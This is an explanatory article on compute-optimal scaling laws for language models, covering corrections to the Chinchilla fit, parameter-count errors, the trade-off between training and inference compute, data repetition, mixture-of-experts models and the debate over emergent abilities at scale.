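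Studies still differ in how they count. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which covers networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses, reports results under three counting conventions. The exponent is 0.748 under Kaplan and colleagues' convention.

### Correcting the fitted formula

The Chinchilla study's third method, the fitted formula, had recommended a much smaller model for Gopher's compute than the other two methods had. Besiroglu and colleagues investigated this discrepancy without access to the original data. They used a graph in which each dot was a training run, read the model size and compute from its position, and inferred the loss from its colour. This gave them 245 of the more than 400 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01 nats. They dropped five runs that had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, then fitted the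 same formula to the other 240.

| Constant | Original value, unrounded | Refitted value | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for parameters, β/(α+β) | 0.454 reported | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Two mistakes affected the published formula. First, Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Second, when searching for the best constants, they averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the search algorithm stopped before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the second mistake, which matters because Besiroglu and colleagues had only a partial and slightly imprecise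 copy of the data.

The early stop also explains why the original paper's confidence interval for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such an interval would have required about 600,000 training runs. The Chinchilla team had estimated its uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data, but each repeat stopped almost where it began, so the estimates barely varied. A proper 80 percent interval is about 0.05 wide.

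The worked example below uses Gopher's compute, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, and the expression for the best model size derived earlier, N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)). Here C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. The original constants, unrounded, give G = 1.30 and an exponent of 0.4565:

N_opt = 1.30 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4565 ≈ 40 billion parameters

D_opt = 9.6 × 10^22 / (40 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 trillion tokens

With the refitted constants, G is 0.120 and the exponent is 0.5126:

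N_opt = 0.120 × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 72 billion parameters

D_opt = 9.6 × 10^22 / (72 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 trillion tokens

The first answer has about 59 tokens per parameter and the second about 18, so the corrected formula is consistent with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 and with the study's other two methods. The error in the original formula doesn't change the study's practical advice.

Besiroglu and colleagues list several analyses that had already relied on the faulty constants, including work on balancing the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, an estimate of carbon footprints, a widely read essay on running out of training text, and some research by their own organisation, Epoch AI.

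### How flat the optimum is

The refitted formula, like the original, predicts almost the same loss for both of these models. The next table uses the refitted constants to show what happens further from the optimum. "Wasted compute" is the share of the budget that a developer could have saved by using the best split to reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss above the optimum (nats) | Wasted compute |
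|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion | 5.3 trillion | 294 | 0.019 | 48% |
| 36 billion | 2.7 trillion | 74 | 0.005 | 16% |
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 145 billion | 660 billion | 4.6 | 0.005 | 16% |
| 289 billion | 330 billion | 1.1 | 0.020 | 49% |

At fixed compute, doubling or halving the model from its optimal size changes the number of tokens per parameter by a factor of four but raises the loss by 0.005 nats. That increase is hard to detect, because changing only the random seed moved the loss by about 0.002 nats among the better-trained small models in Porian and colleagues' RefinedWeb experiments. A single pair of large runs could easily fail to show whether 18 or 59 tokens per parameter was better.

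The differences look larger in the last column, which expresses them as wasted compute. Further reductions in loss take so much compute that a difference of 0.005 nats is equivalent to about a sixth of the compute budget. Choosing 40 billion parameters instead of 72 billion would waste about 11 percent of the compute. Gopher, which is close to the bottom row, wasted nearly half of its compute by this measure.

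### Errors in the parameter counts

The original study also reports the sizes of its models inconsistently. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared the reported parameter counts of 50 models with the counts implied by their listed widths, depths and other dimensions. None matched. The reported counts were higher by 7.4 percent on average and by as much as 15.2 percent. A modified formula that counts five blocks of parameters in each attention layer, instead of the standard four, reproduced 44 of the 50 reported counts, but it isn't clear why that formula would be correct.

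The discrepancy mattered little. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated Besiroglu and colleagues' fit with the reported counts, the standard formula and the modified formula, and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The ratio varied least with compute under the standard formula, falling by about 0.6 for each tenfold increase, compared with about 1.2 for the reported counts.

Schaeffer and colleagues then introduced larger errors on purpose. Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor changes the best ratio but not its trend, so parameters and tokens still grow at equal rates. Random errors mostly make the estimates less certain. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters distorts the results more, because it changes the counts of small models by a much larger proportion than those of large ones. As this fixed error went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million parameters,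 the fitted α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. The best ratio fell with compute at one extreme and rose at the other. Errors that stretch or compress the whole range of model sizes have a similar effect.

Leaving out embeddings is roughly a fixed error of this kind, which connects the result to the dispute with the 2020 study. Both problems come from mismeasuring small models, and fitting a straight line through the results then extends the error to large ones.

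Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla. Their tests support this with regard to parameter counts. But every test reused the same training runs, so the study doesn't show whether another dataset or a newer network would also give a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

### Biased parabolas and the Llama 3 fit

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the IsoFLOP method to plan its largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, then extrapolated the best token counts to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the largest experimental budget. The extrapolation gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio.

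Some of that difference may come from the method's use of parabolas. Czech and colleagues generated noise-free losses from chosen formulas and tested whether the IsoFLOP method could recover the right answer. It did so perfectly when α and β were equal and the models were centred on the best size. When α and β differ, an IsoFLOP curve is steeper on one side, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is not the lowest point of the curve. The shift is the same proportion at every budget, so the method correctly estimates how fast the best model size grows with compute, even though it gets the size itself wrong.

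The error is small when the exponents α and β are as close as Chinchilla's. It reached about 5 percent of the token count when the models ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size, and 0.3 percent when they ranged from half to twice the best size. When α was three times β, the error reached 23 percent with the wider range.

The choice of model sizes can also cause errors. Researchers don't know the best size in advance, so they may train too many models on one side of it. If they misjudge it by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again unaffected. If the misjudgement grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too, and extrapolation magnifies the error. Czech and colleagues saw signs of both problems in the published curves from Chinchilla, Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

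To estimate the cost, they read the data points off Meta's graph and fitted both the parabolas and the full loss formula. The parabolas gave a token count about 60 percent higher than the formula did. At Llama 3's budget, following the parabolas would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million at $2 an hour per chip, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. If 16.55 trillion tokens was 60 percent too many, the best choice was roughly 10 trillion tokens for a model with about 600 billion parameters, or 17 tokens per parameter.

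The unequal exponents explain little of this waste, since Llama 3's are nearly equal. When Czech and colleagues simulated Llama 3's loss formula with narrow, drifting samples, only 0.2 percent of the compute was wasted. The waste in the real data came mainly from a set of badly placed runs and some budgets at which the curve hardly bent. With these removed, the parabolas and the formula nearly agreed. The 6.5 percent figure also depends on the fitted formula being accurate far beyond the data, which nobody has tested.

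### Equal growth and the ratio of 20

The evidence for roughly equal growth is strong because it comes from different teams, datasets and methods. Czech and colleagues collected published exponents, including DeepSeek's for three collections of text. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a set of transformers trained for comparison with xLSTMs, a type of recurrent network. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted a new formula to two large grids of runs, the public Farseer grid and their own. The last column of the table, calculated from the exponents, shows how the best number of tokens per parameter changes when compute rises tenfold.

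| Study | Exponent for parameters | Change in tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | up 5% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted formula | 0.51 | down 6% |
| Porian and colleagues, RefinedWeb | 0.50 | up 1% |
| DeepSeek, three collections of text | 0.45 to 0.58 | up 26% to down 30% |
| Llama 3 | 0.46 | up 19% |
| *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, transformers | 0.58 | down 29% |
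| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.56 | down 22% |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.46 | up 18% |

All of these exponents are much closer to 0.5 than to 0.73, but small differences from 0.5 add up. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would rise to about 33 with Llama 3's exponent, or fall to about 7 with the xLSTM study's exponent for transformers.

Some of the variation probably reflects the data. DeepSeek's researchers got their highest exponent from OpenWebText2 and thought that better text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspected that DeepSeek's runs had repeated some of it. The method of analysis also matters. Czech and colleagues got an exponent of about 0.57 from 217 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, while Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.51 from 240. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026)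 reports that growth as C^0.5 fits both the Chinchilla and the Farseer data well, although Videau and colleagues got 0.56 from Farseer.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is much less secure than the growth rate. *Neural Scaling Universality* sets both loss exponents to one third on theoretical grounds. To get the best ratio, one then divides the data coefficient by the parameter coefficient and cubes the result, so a 10 percent error in that quotient changes the ratio by about a third. The coefficients also depend on the training recipe. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses 20 tokens per parameter as a reference point but notes that the figure came from a different model family, optimiser, tokeniser and mix of text. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, the law fitted to pulse-based networks recommended only about three tokens per parameter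 at 10^20 FLOP. Even for the original Chinchilla runs, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit at 10^26 FLOP.

The loss formula itself may be too simple. Its separate terms imply that the benefit of extra parameters does not depend on how much text the model reads. Videau and colleagues found that it does, at least in their two grids: increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding the constant:

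L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The fitted values of k were between 0.31 and 0.45. On the largest of their own runs, which they had left out of the fit, the new formula cut the average error from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. The Chinchilla formula was least accurate for models trained on very little or very much text for their size. On the original Chinchilla data, k was much closer to 1 and the two formulas were about equally accurate, so Hoffmann and colleagues' choice was reasonable for the runs they had.

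The change matters for extrapolation because, on the Farseer data, the two formulas' recommended ratios differ by about a factor of ten at compute one order of magnitude beyond the runs. The estimate of irreducible loss is also sensitive to the formula, falling from 0.45 to 0.03 nats on Farseer and from 1.75 to 1.14 on the team's own data. None of the runs came close enough to this floor to distinguish a constant from a term that declines very slowly, so Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor vanishes. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found a similar sensitivity with a formula that includes batch size. The best model sizes under that formula matched those of an ordinary Chinchilla fit over only a small range of compute.

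A developer who wants a precise ratio therefore has to measure it for its own network and data, but this doesn't have to take a full grid of experiments. Videau and colleagues trained small models on widely varying amounts of text and larger models on only a little text, then fitted their formula to those runs alone, which took between a tenth and a fifth of the compute of the full grid. For runs with either more parameters or more text than those in the fit, the formula predicted results about as well as, or better than, the Chinchilla formula fitted to the full grid.

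## When developers depart from the compute-optimal ratio

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards and assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. Developers who expect heavy use, or who are short of good text, have reason to choose another ratio. Many developers now train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter.

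### The cost of running a model

A trained model needs only the forward calculation to process a token, which takes about 2N operations. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this to the cost of training:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

Here T is the number of tokens the model will process for its users, in both prompts and replies. Hoffmann and colleagues had looked for the lowest loss at a fixed amount of compute, whereas Sardana and colleagues looked for the least total compute needed to reach a fixed loss. A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text, and it then uses less compute for every token it processes.

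The refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues show the size of this trade. For Gopher's training compute, they favour a model with 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. Its loss above the floor is 0.0807 nats from the parameter term plus 0.0765 from the data term. If the developer halves the model and wants the same loss:

parameter term = 0.0807 × 2^0.3478 = 0.1027

data term = 0.0807 + 0.0765 − 0.1027 = 0.0545

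tokens = 1.33 trillion × (0.0765/0.0545)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 3.4 trillion

The smaller model has half the parameters but needs about 2.5 times as much text, so training it takes 26 percent more compute, or an extra 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It then uses 7.2 × 10^10 fewer FLOP for each token served, so its total compute is lower after about 2.1 trillion tokens. Serving that many would take nearly six years at a billion tokens a day, or about seven months at ten billion.

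| Parameters | Tokens for the same loss | Tokens per parameter | Extra training compute | Tokens served before it pays off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | | |
| 50 billion | 2.0 trillion | 41 | 6% | 0.75 trillion |
| 36 billion | 3.4 trillion | 94 | 26% | 2.1 trillion |
| 18 billion | 24 trillion | 1,340 | 350% | 19 trillion |

The first reductions in size take little extra compute because the loss changes little near the optimum, but later ones take far more. Below about 11 billion parameters, the formula implies that no amount of text would let the smaller model match the original's loss, because the parameter term alone exceeds the original's total loss above the floor.

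Sardana and colleagues found that the compute-optimal ratio is nearly right when a model will process far fewer tokens for users than it was trained on. With heavier use, the best model is smaller. A developer who wanted the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expected to serve 10 trillion tokens could use 28 percent less compute across training and use by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. That figure is based on the original Chinchilla constants; with the refitted ones, the same reduction in size reduces compute by about 41 percent, mainly because the larger model needs less training, so running it makes up more of the total.

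Counting operations also understates the benefit of small models, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. Sardana and colleagues assumed that training uses 50 percent of a chip's peak speed and generation uses 1 percent. For 2 trillion tokens of demand, a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters uses only 1.3 percent more compute than the model of equal quality that uses the least, but under these assumptions it costs 36 percent more than the cheapest model of equal quality.

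This calculation is consistent with the Chinchilla result, since it uses the same loss formula to minimise a different quantity. But it applies the formula at ratios that Hoffmann and colleagues hardly tested, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling as the ratio rose, although only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. However, formulas fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of further text, so the 18-billion row in the table is probably optimistic.

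Some developers also let a model attempt each problem many times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On a fixed budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. The researchers fitted one formula for loss and another for accuracy to 106 models, and under both formulas the best model had far more than 20 training tokens per parameter. They then built overtrained models, which did better than compute-optimal ones both before and after fine-tuning. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, though. In practice, repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to identify a correct one.

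### How far current models go

*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collects the sizes and training token counts of 257 base models, including releases from 2025 and 2026. In the table, "dense" means that a model uses all its parameters for every token.

| Type of model | Median tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
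| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

Meta sharply increased the training data for its small models over three generations. According to Sardana and colleagues, the first LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, its Llama 2 successor on 2 trillion, and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. The ratio rose from about 140 tokens per parameter to almost 1,900.

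By the 6ND rule, Llama 3 8B took more training compute than Chinchilla. The refitted Chinchilla formula suggests that a model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the compute used for Llama 3 8B. Once in use, the smaller model would make up the difference after processing roughly 11 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because Meta used different data and a different network, but a developer would have to expect use on that scale for such a ratio to make sense on compute alone. A small model also needs less memory, which may be the deciding factor if it has to run on a phone or laptop.

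Czech and colleagues note that developers deliberately overtrain small and medium-sized models but often still train the largest model in a family near the compute-optimal point. The largest Llama 3 model, for example, was close to Meta's own fitted optimum.

The compute-optimal ratio is uncertain, so a high ratio doesn't always mean a model is overtrained. For example, when fitted to the Farseer runs, Chinchilla's formula gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while the formula from Videau and colleagues gives 20 to 40, as does a direct estimate from the data. A model trained with that much compute on 200 tokens per parameter would be undertrained by the first formula and heavily overtrained by the second.

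The ratio of training tokens to parameters means little for some small models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, a 2026 comparison of 23 language models, describes how Mistral made its Ministral 3 models, which have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The company started with a 24-billion-parameter model, repeatedly removed parts of it, and trained the smaller versions to imitate the original. Much of what the smaller models learned came from the original model's training, but their token counts don't include the tokens used in that training.

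### Repeating scarce text

The Chinchilla formula treats every training token as new. A developer with too little text can go through it several times, and each pass is called an epoch. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed replacing D in the formula with a smaller number of effective tokens:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Huang and colleagues, who built on this formula, got an R* of 14.6 for models with 100 unique tokens per parameter. With that value, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.4, and 40 are worth 14.6. The total can't exceed 15.6, however many times the text is repeated. These figures roughly match the 2023 findings. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises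 them, training for about four epochs does almost no harm compared with using fresh text, and repetition brings useful gains until about 16 epochs and none after 40.

Later experiments have shown that extra repeats can be harmful, whereas under this formula they can only become useless. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the loss started to rise when the researchers repeated text too many times. This is overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training text that don't help it predict new text.

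Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for it. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Repeated tokens still count in full in the data term, but they also increase the last term, which grows with the model's size relative to the amount of unique text. P is a fitted constant. In a more flexible version, each further repeat does more damage than the one before. Beyond a certain compute budget, a developer should therefore stop adding epochs and instead train a larger model for fewer epochs.

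To test this advice, Lovelace and colleagues used each formula to choose a model for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, then trained the models. The losses here are converted from the perplexities they reported.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
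| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice in 2023, to favour smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the 2023 study's basic constants, which came from Chinchilla runs on C4. The study's own runs also used C4, but with different software and a different tokenizer, and the borrowed constants explained only 71 percent of the variation among its single-epoch runs. Refitted constants explained 99 percent, and with them the two analyses agreed.

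The best number of epochs also depends on weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. Raising it to ten times the standard value cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent, but made single-epoch training worse. For 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the formula's optimum was 3 billion parameters and two epochs with standard weight decay, but 1 billion parameters and six epochs with the stronger setting. The smaller model's loss was about 0.13 nats lower.

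Repeating text departs from the law more seriously than overtraining does, because the law assumes fresh text. The formula also handles repetition poorly because it has separate terms for model size and data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, tuning the number of epochs and the weight decay each time. Less unique text raised the loss more for larger models, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts the same increase at every size. A formula that combines the two terms, much like the one from Videau and colleagues, cut the typical error on held-out runs from 0.031 to 0.006 nats. Huang and colleagues also found that simply adding the terms made the error about three times larger.

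These experiments are tiny by commercial standards, and some involve extreme shortages of unique data. The largest model in Xu and colleagues' study had 1.4 billion parameters and as little as one unique token for every 14 parameters. By contrast, Huang and colleagues calculate that the median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters would have at least 260 unique tokens per parameter even if its developer had trained it for four epochs. Shortages matter more for the largest models, for specialised subjects such as mathematics, and for languages with little written material.

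### Better training text

Higher-quality text changes the formula's constants. If the model learns more from each token, the data term becomes smaller and the best ratio falls. If both exponents were 0.35, reducing B by 10 percent would lower the best ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to about 15. This is consistent with the view of DeepSeek's researchers that better text favours larger models.

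Gains from better text are therefore consistent with the scaling law, but they make differences between models hard to explain. Llama 3 8B had 15 times as much training text as the first LLaMA model of similar size, and Meta may also have improved the quality of the text and the network. Sardana and colleagues warn that applying the Chinchilla constants to such a comparison would probably overstate the effect of the quantity of text.

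Filtering for only the best text also leaves less of it. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a heavily filtered collection, overfitting began after a similar number of epochs. A developer who filters strictly gets more from each token but can train on fewer tokens before repetition becomes harmful.

### Sparse models

Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts that could serve as N. Many of their layers contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through a few of them. The active parameters are those a token passes through, while the total includes every expert. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) estimates training compute per token as six times the active parameters, so the 6ND rule still works if N means active parameters. But the loss also depends on the total,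 because the experts that a given token skips also store what the model has learned.

The ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore ambiguous. If a model has 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, and trains on 8 trillion tokens, it has 400 tokens per active parameter but only 20 per total parameter. Huang and colleagues report a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter for these models, so their figure can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's ratio.

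The power laws seem to carry over to mixture-of-experts models. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that adding experts often changes the constants more than the exponents, and that developers should still increase training text and active parameters together. Developers also have to decide what share of the parameters should be inactive for each token, which the original formula doesn't cover.

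Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a law that includes this share, using models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of training operations, a larger inactive share always lowered the predicted loss, up to about 98.5 percent, the limit of their data. A best value appeared only when they accounted for hardware, because very sparse models need more memory and more communication between chips, which leaves less time for useful calculation. For four servers running for five days, the best design had a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest one.

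## The view that abilities appear at thresholds of scale

Developers divide compute between parameters and tokens to get a low loss. But people want models to do particular things, and in 2022 researchers began to argue that loss doesn't reliably predict whether they can. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, described large models as having predictable loss but unpredictable abilities. A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined such abilities and collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

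### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Besides three-digit addition, Ganguli and colleagues gave two examples of scores that rose abruptly with model size. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 percent. Google's models for writing computer programs barely improved over two orders of magnitude in size, but then the share of their programs that worked rose from 6 percent at 68 billion parameters to 13 percent at 138 billion.

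Ganguli and colleagues thought that this combination creates a practical problem. Developers can predict the loss, so a very large model looks like a fairly safe investment, but they don't know which abilities it will have, and some could be harmful. An ability may also go unnoticed after training until someone enters the right prompt. For example, the fantasy game AI Dungeon ran on a version of GPT-3 adapted for role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

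### The 2022 definition

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The idea goes back to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, "More Is Different", about how quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour.

The definition comes with two further claims. The first is sharpness, meaning that as training compute increases, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above chance. The second is unpredictability, since anyone who had only the smaller models' scores would have extended a flat line. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which argues that the choice of scoring method creates the jumps, also names these two features as what makes the claim of emergence interesting. A rise can be unpredictable without being sharp if the score increases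 gradually after a long flat stretch.

The definition remains in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it, while noting that critics dispute the suddenness.

### The examples and their scales

Most of the examples use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one, and the model gets no further training. Wei and colleagues also count a technique as emergent if it helps large models but not small ones. The table gives the smallest model that showed each ability and the next smaller one in the same comparison. The last column shows how many times more compute the larger model used.

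| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Training compute (FLOP) | Next smaller model | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 6.7 billion | 1.9 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 13 billion | 14 |
| MMLU, average over all subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 13 billion | 14 |
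| TruthfulQA (resisting common falsehoods) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 7.1 billion | 39 |
| Gains from fine-tuning on instructions | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 8 billion | 19 |
| Gains from chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 8 billion | 19 |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 62 billion | 9 |

On MMLU, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, while the largest, trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, did much better. Some thresholds are far lower. Training a model to write out its intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters and 9 × 10^19 FLOP.

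The arithmetic threshold depends on what counts as having the ability. Wei and colleagues place it at 13 billion parameters, but GPT-3 got only 8 percent of three-digit additions right at that size, and Brown and colleagues saw the significant jump between 13 billion and 175 billion. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) also describes GPT-3's addition curve as flat up to 13 billion. GPT-3 seems to be doing more than recalling memorized answers. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 addition test problems in the training text, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1.

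Chain-of-thought prompting includes example problems solved step by step in the prompt, which leads the model to write out its own steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that this helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. The method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. It helped little or not at all on problems that needed only one step.

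To see how common such jumps are, Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench by the shape of their curves. Two of the researchers judged the curves by eye, since "near chance" has no exact boundary. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks even though the most famous example comes from it. Wei's later *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects and 19 other tasks and techniques.

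### The Word in Context episode

In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gets 50 percent. In 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that the largest GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, even with 32 solved examples in the prompt. They tried several other wordings of the question without success. GPT-3 was also weak at other comparisons, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

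Brown and colleagues thought the model's design might be responsible. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so it represents each word using only what came before. A bidirectional model can use the words on both sides, which may help on tasks that involve looking back and comparing two passages. Such models usually learn by filling in missing or corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. Brown and colleagues suggested building a bidirectional model at GPT-3's size. Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, later also scored at chance when given one solved example in the prompt, although it was trained with nearly twice GPT-3's compute.

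Google later trained PaLM, which also works from left to right. The 62-billion-parameter version was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter version with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The score rose well above chance between the two, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the flat curve in 2020 that left-to-right models could not do the task.

The episode shows that a bidirectional design wasn't necessary, but it doesn't show that PaLM's scale was necessary. BERT-Large, a much smaller bidirectional model, had scored 69.6 percent after training on the task itself. Scores also depend on the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a left-to-right model trained with about a third of PaLM's compute scored 51.3 percent with one solved example in the prompt and 58.5 percent with several. This result calls for some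 caution because GPT-3 scored 55.3 percent in the same comparison but only at chance on the official test questions.

### Suggested causes and acknowledged caveats

Wei and colleagues said there were few compelling explanations for thresholds, but offered two possibilities. A problem that takes several reasoning steps in sequence may require a network with at least a proportional number of layers. To answer questions about facts, a model may need enough parameters to store them.

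Neither limited depth nor limited storage capacity explains well why abilities would appear at thresholds of scale. Chain-of-thought prompting spreads the steps over many tokens, so a model no longer has to do them all in one pass through its layers. If depth were the main obstacle, this should have helped small models, but it made their performance worse. Storage capacity grows gradually with the number of parameters, so by itself it predicts a steady rise in factual knowledge rather than a jump.

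Wei and colleagues also avoided claiming that any ability requires a particular amount of compute. Better data, a different network or a better training method could lower a threshold, and their survey contained evidence of this. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not, even though both had used more training compute. Possible reasons include PaLM's larger share of non-English text and code, and a tokeniser that splits numbers into single digits. Wei and colleagues also plotted MMLU scores against loss on Wikipedia text, and suggested treating emergence as a function of several related quantities.

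The most important caveat is that small models can improve at a task while their scores stay flat. For six of the BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues measured LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on the correct answers as well as its score. Up to about 10^22 FLOP, the loss was already falling while the scores stayed near chance.

This weakens the idea that the ability comes from nowhere, but it didn't let Wei and colleagues predict the jump. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve bent at about the scale where the score took off. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss at first fell for right and wrong answers alike. Accuracy rose substantially only when the two losses began to diverge, and nothing in the earlier decline showed when that would happen.

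### How few models lie on each curve

Developers rarely train many sizes of the same model, so most of the curves have only a few points. Wei and colleagues list eight sizes of GPT-3, four each of Gopher and Chinchilla, and three of PaLM. Gopher has no size between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a gap of about fortyfold in compute. The graph would look the same whether Gopher's TruthfulQA score climbed steadily across that gap or stayed at chance until 250 billion parameters and then jumped.

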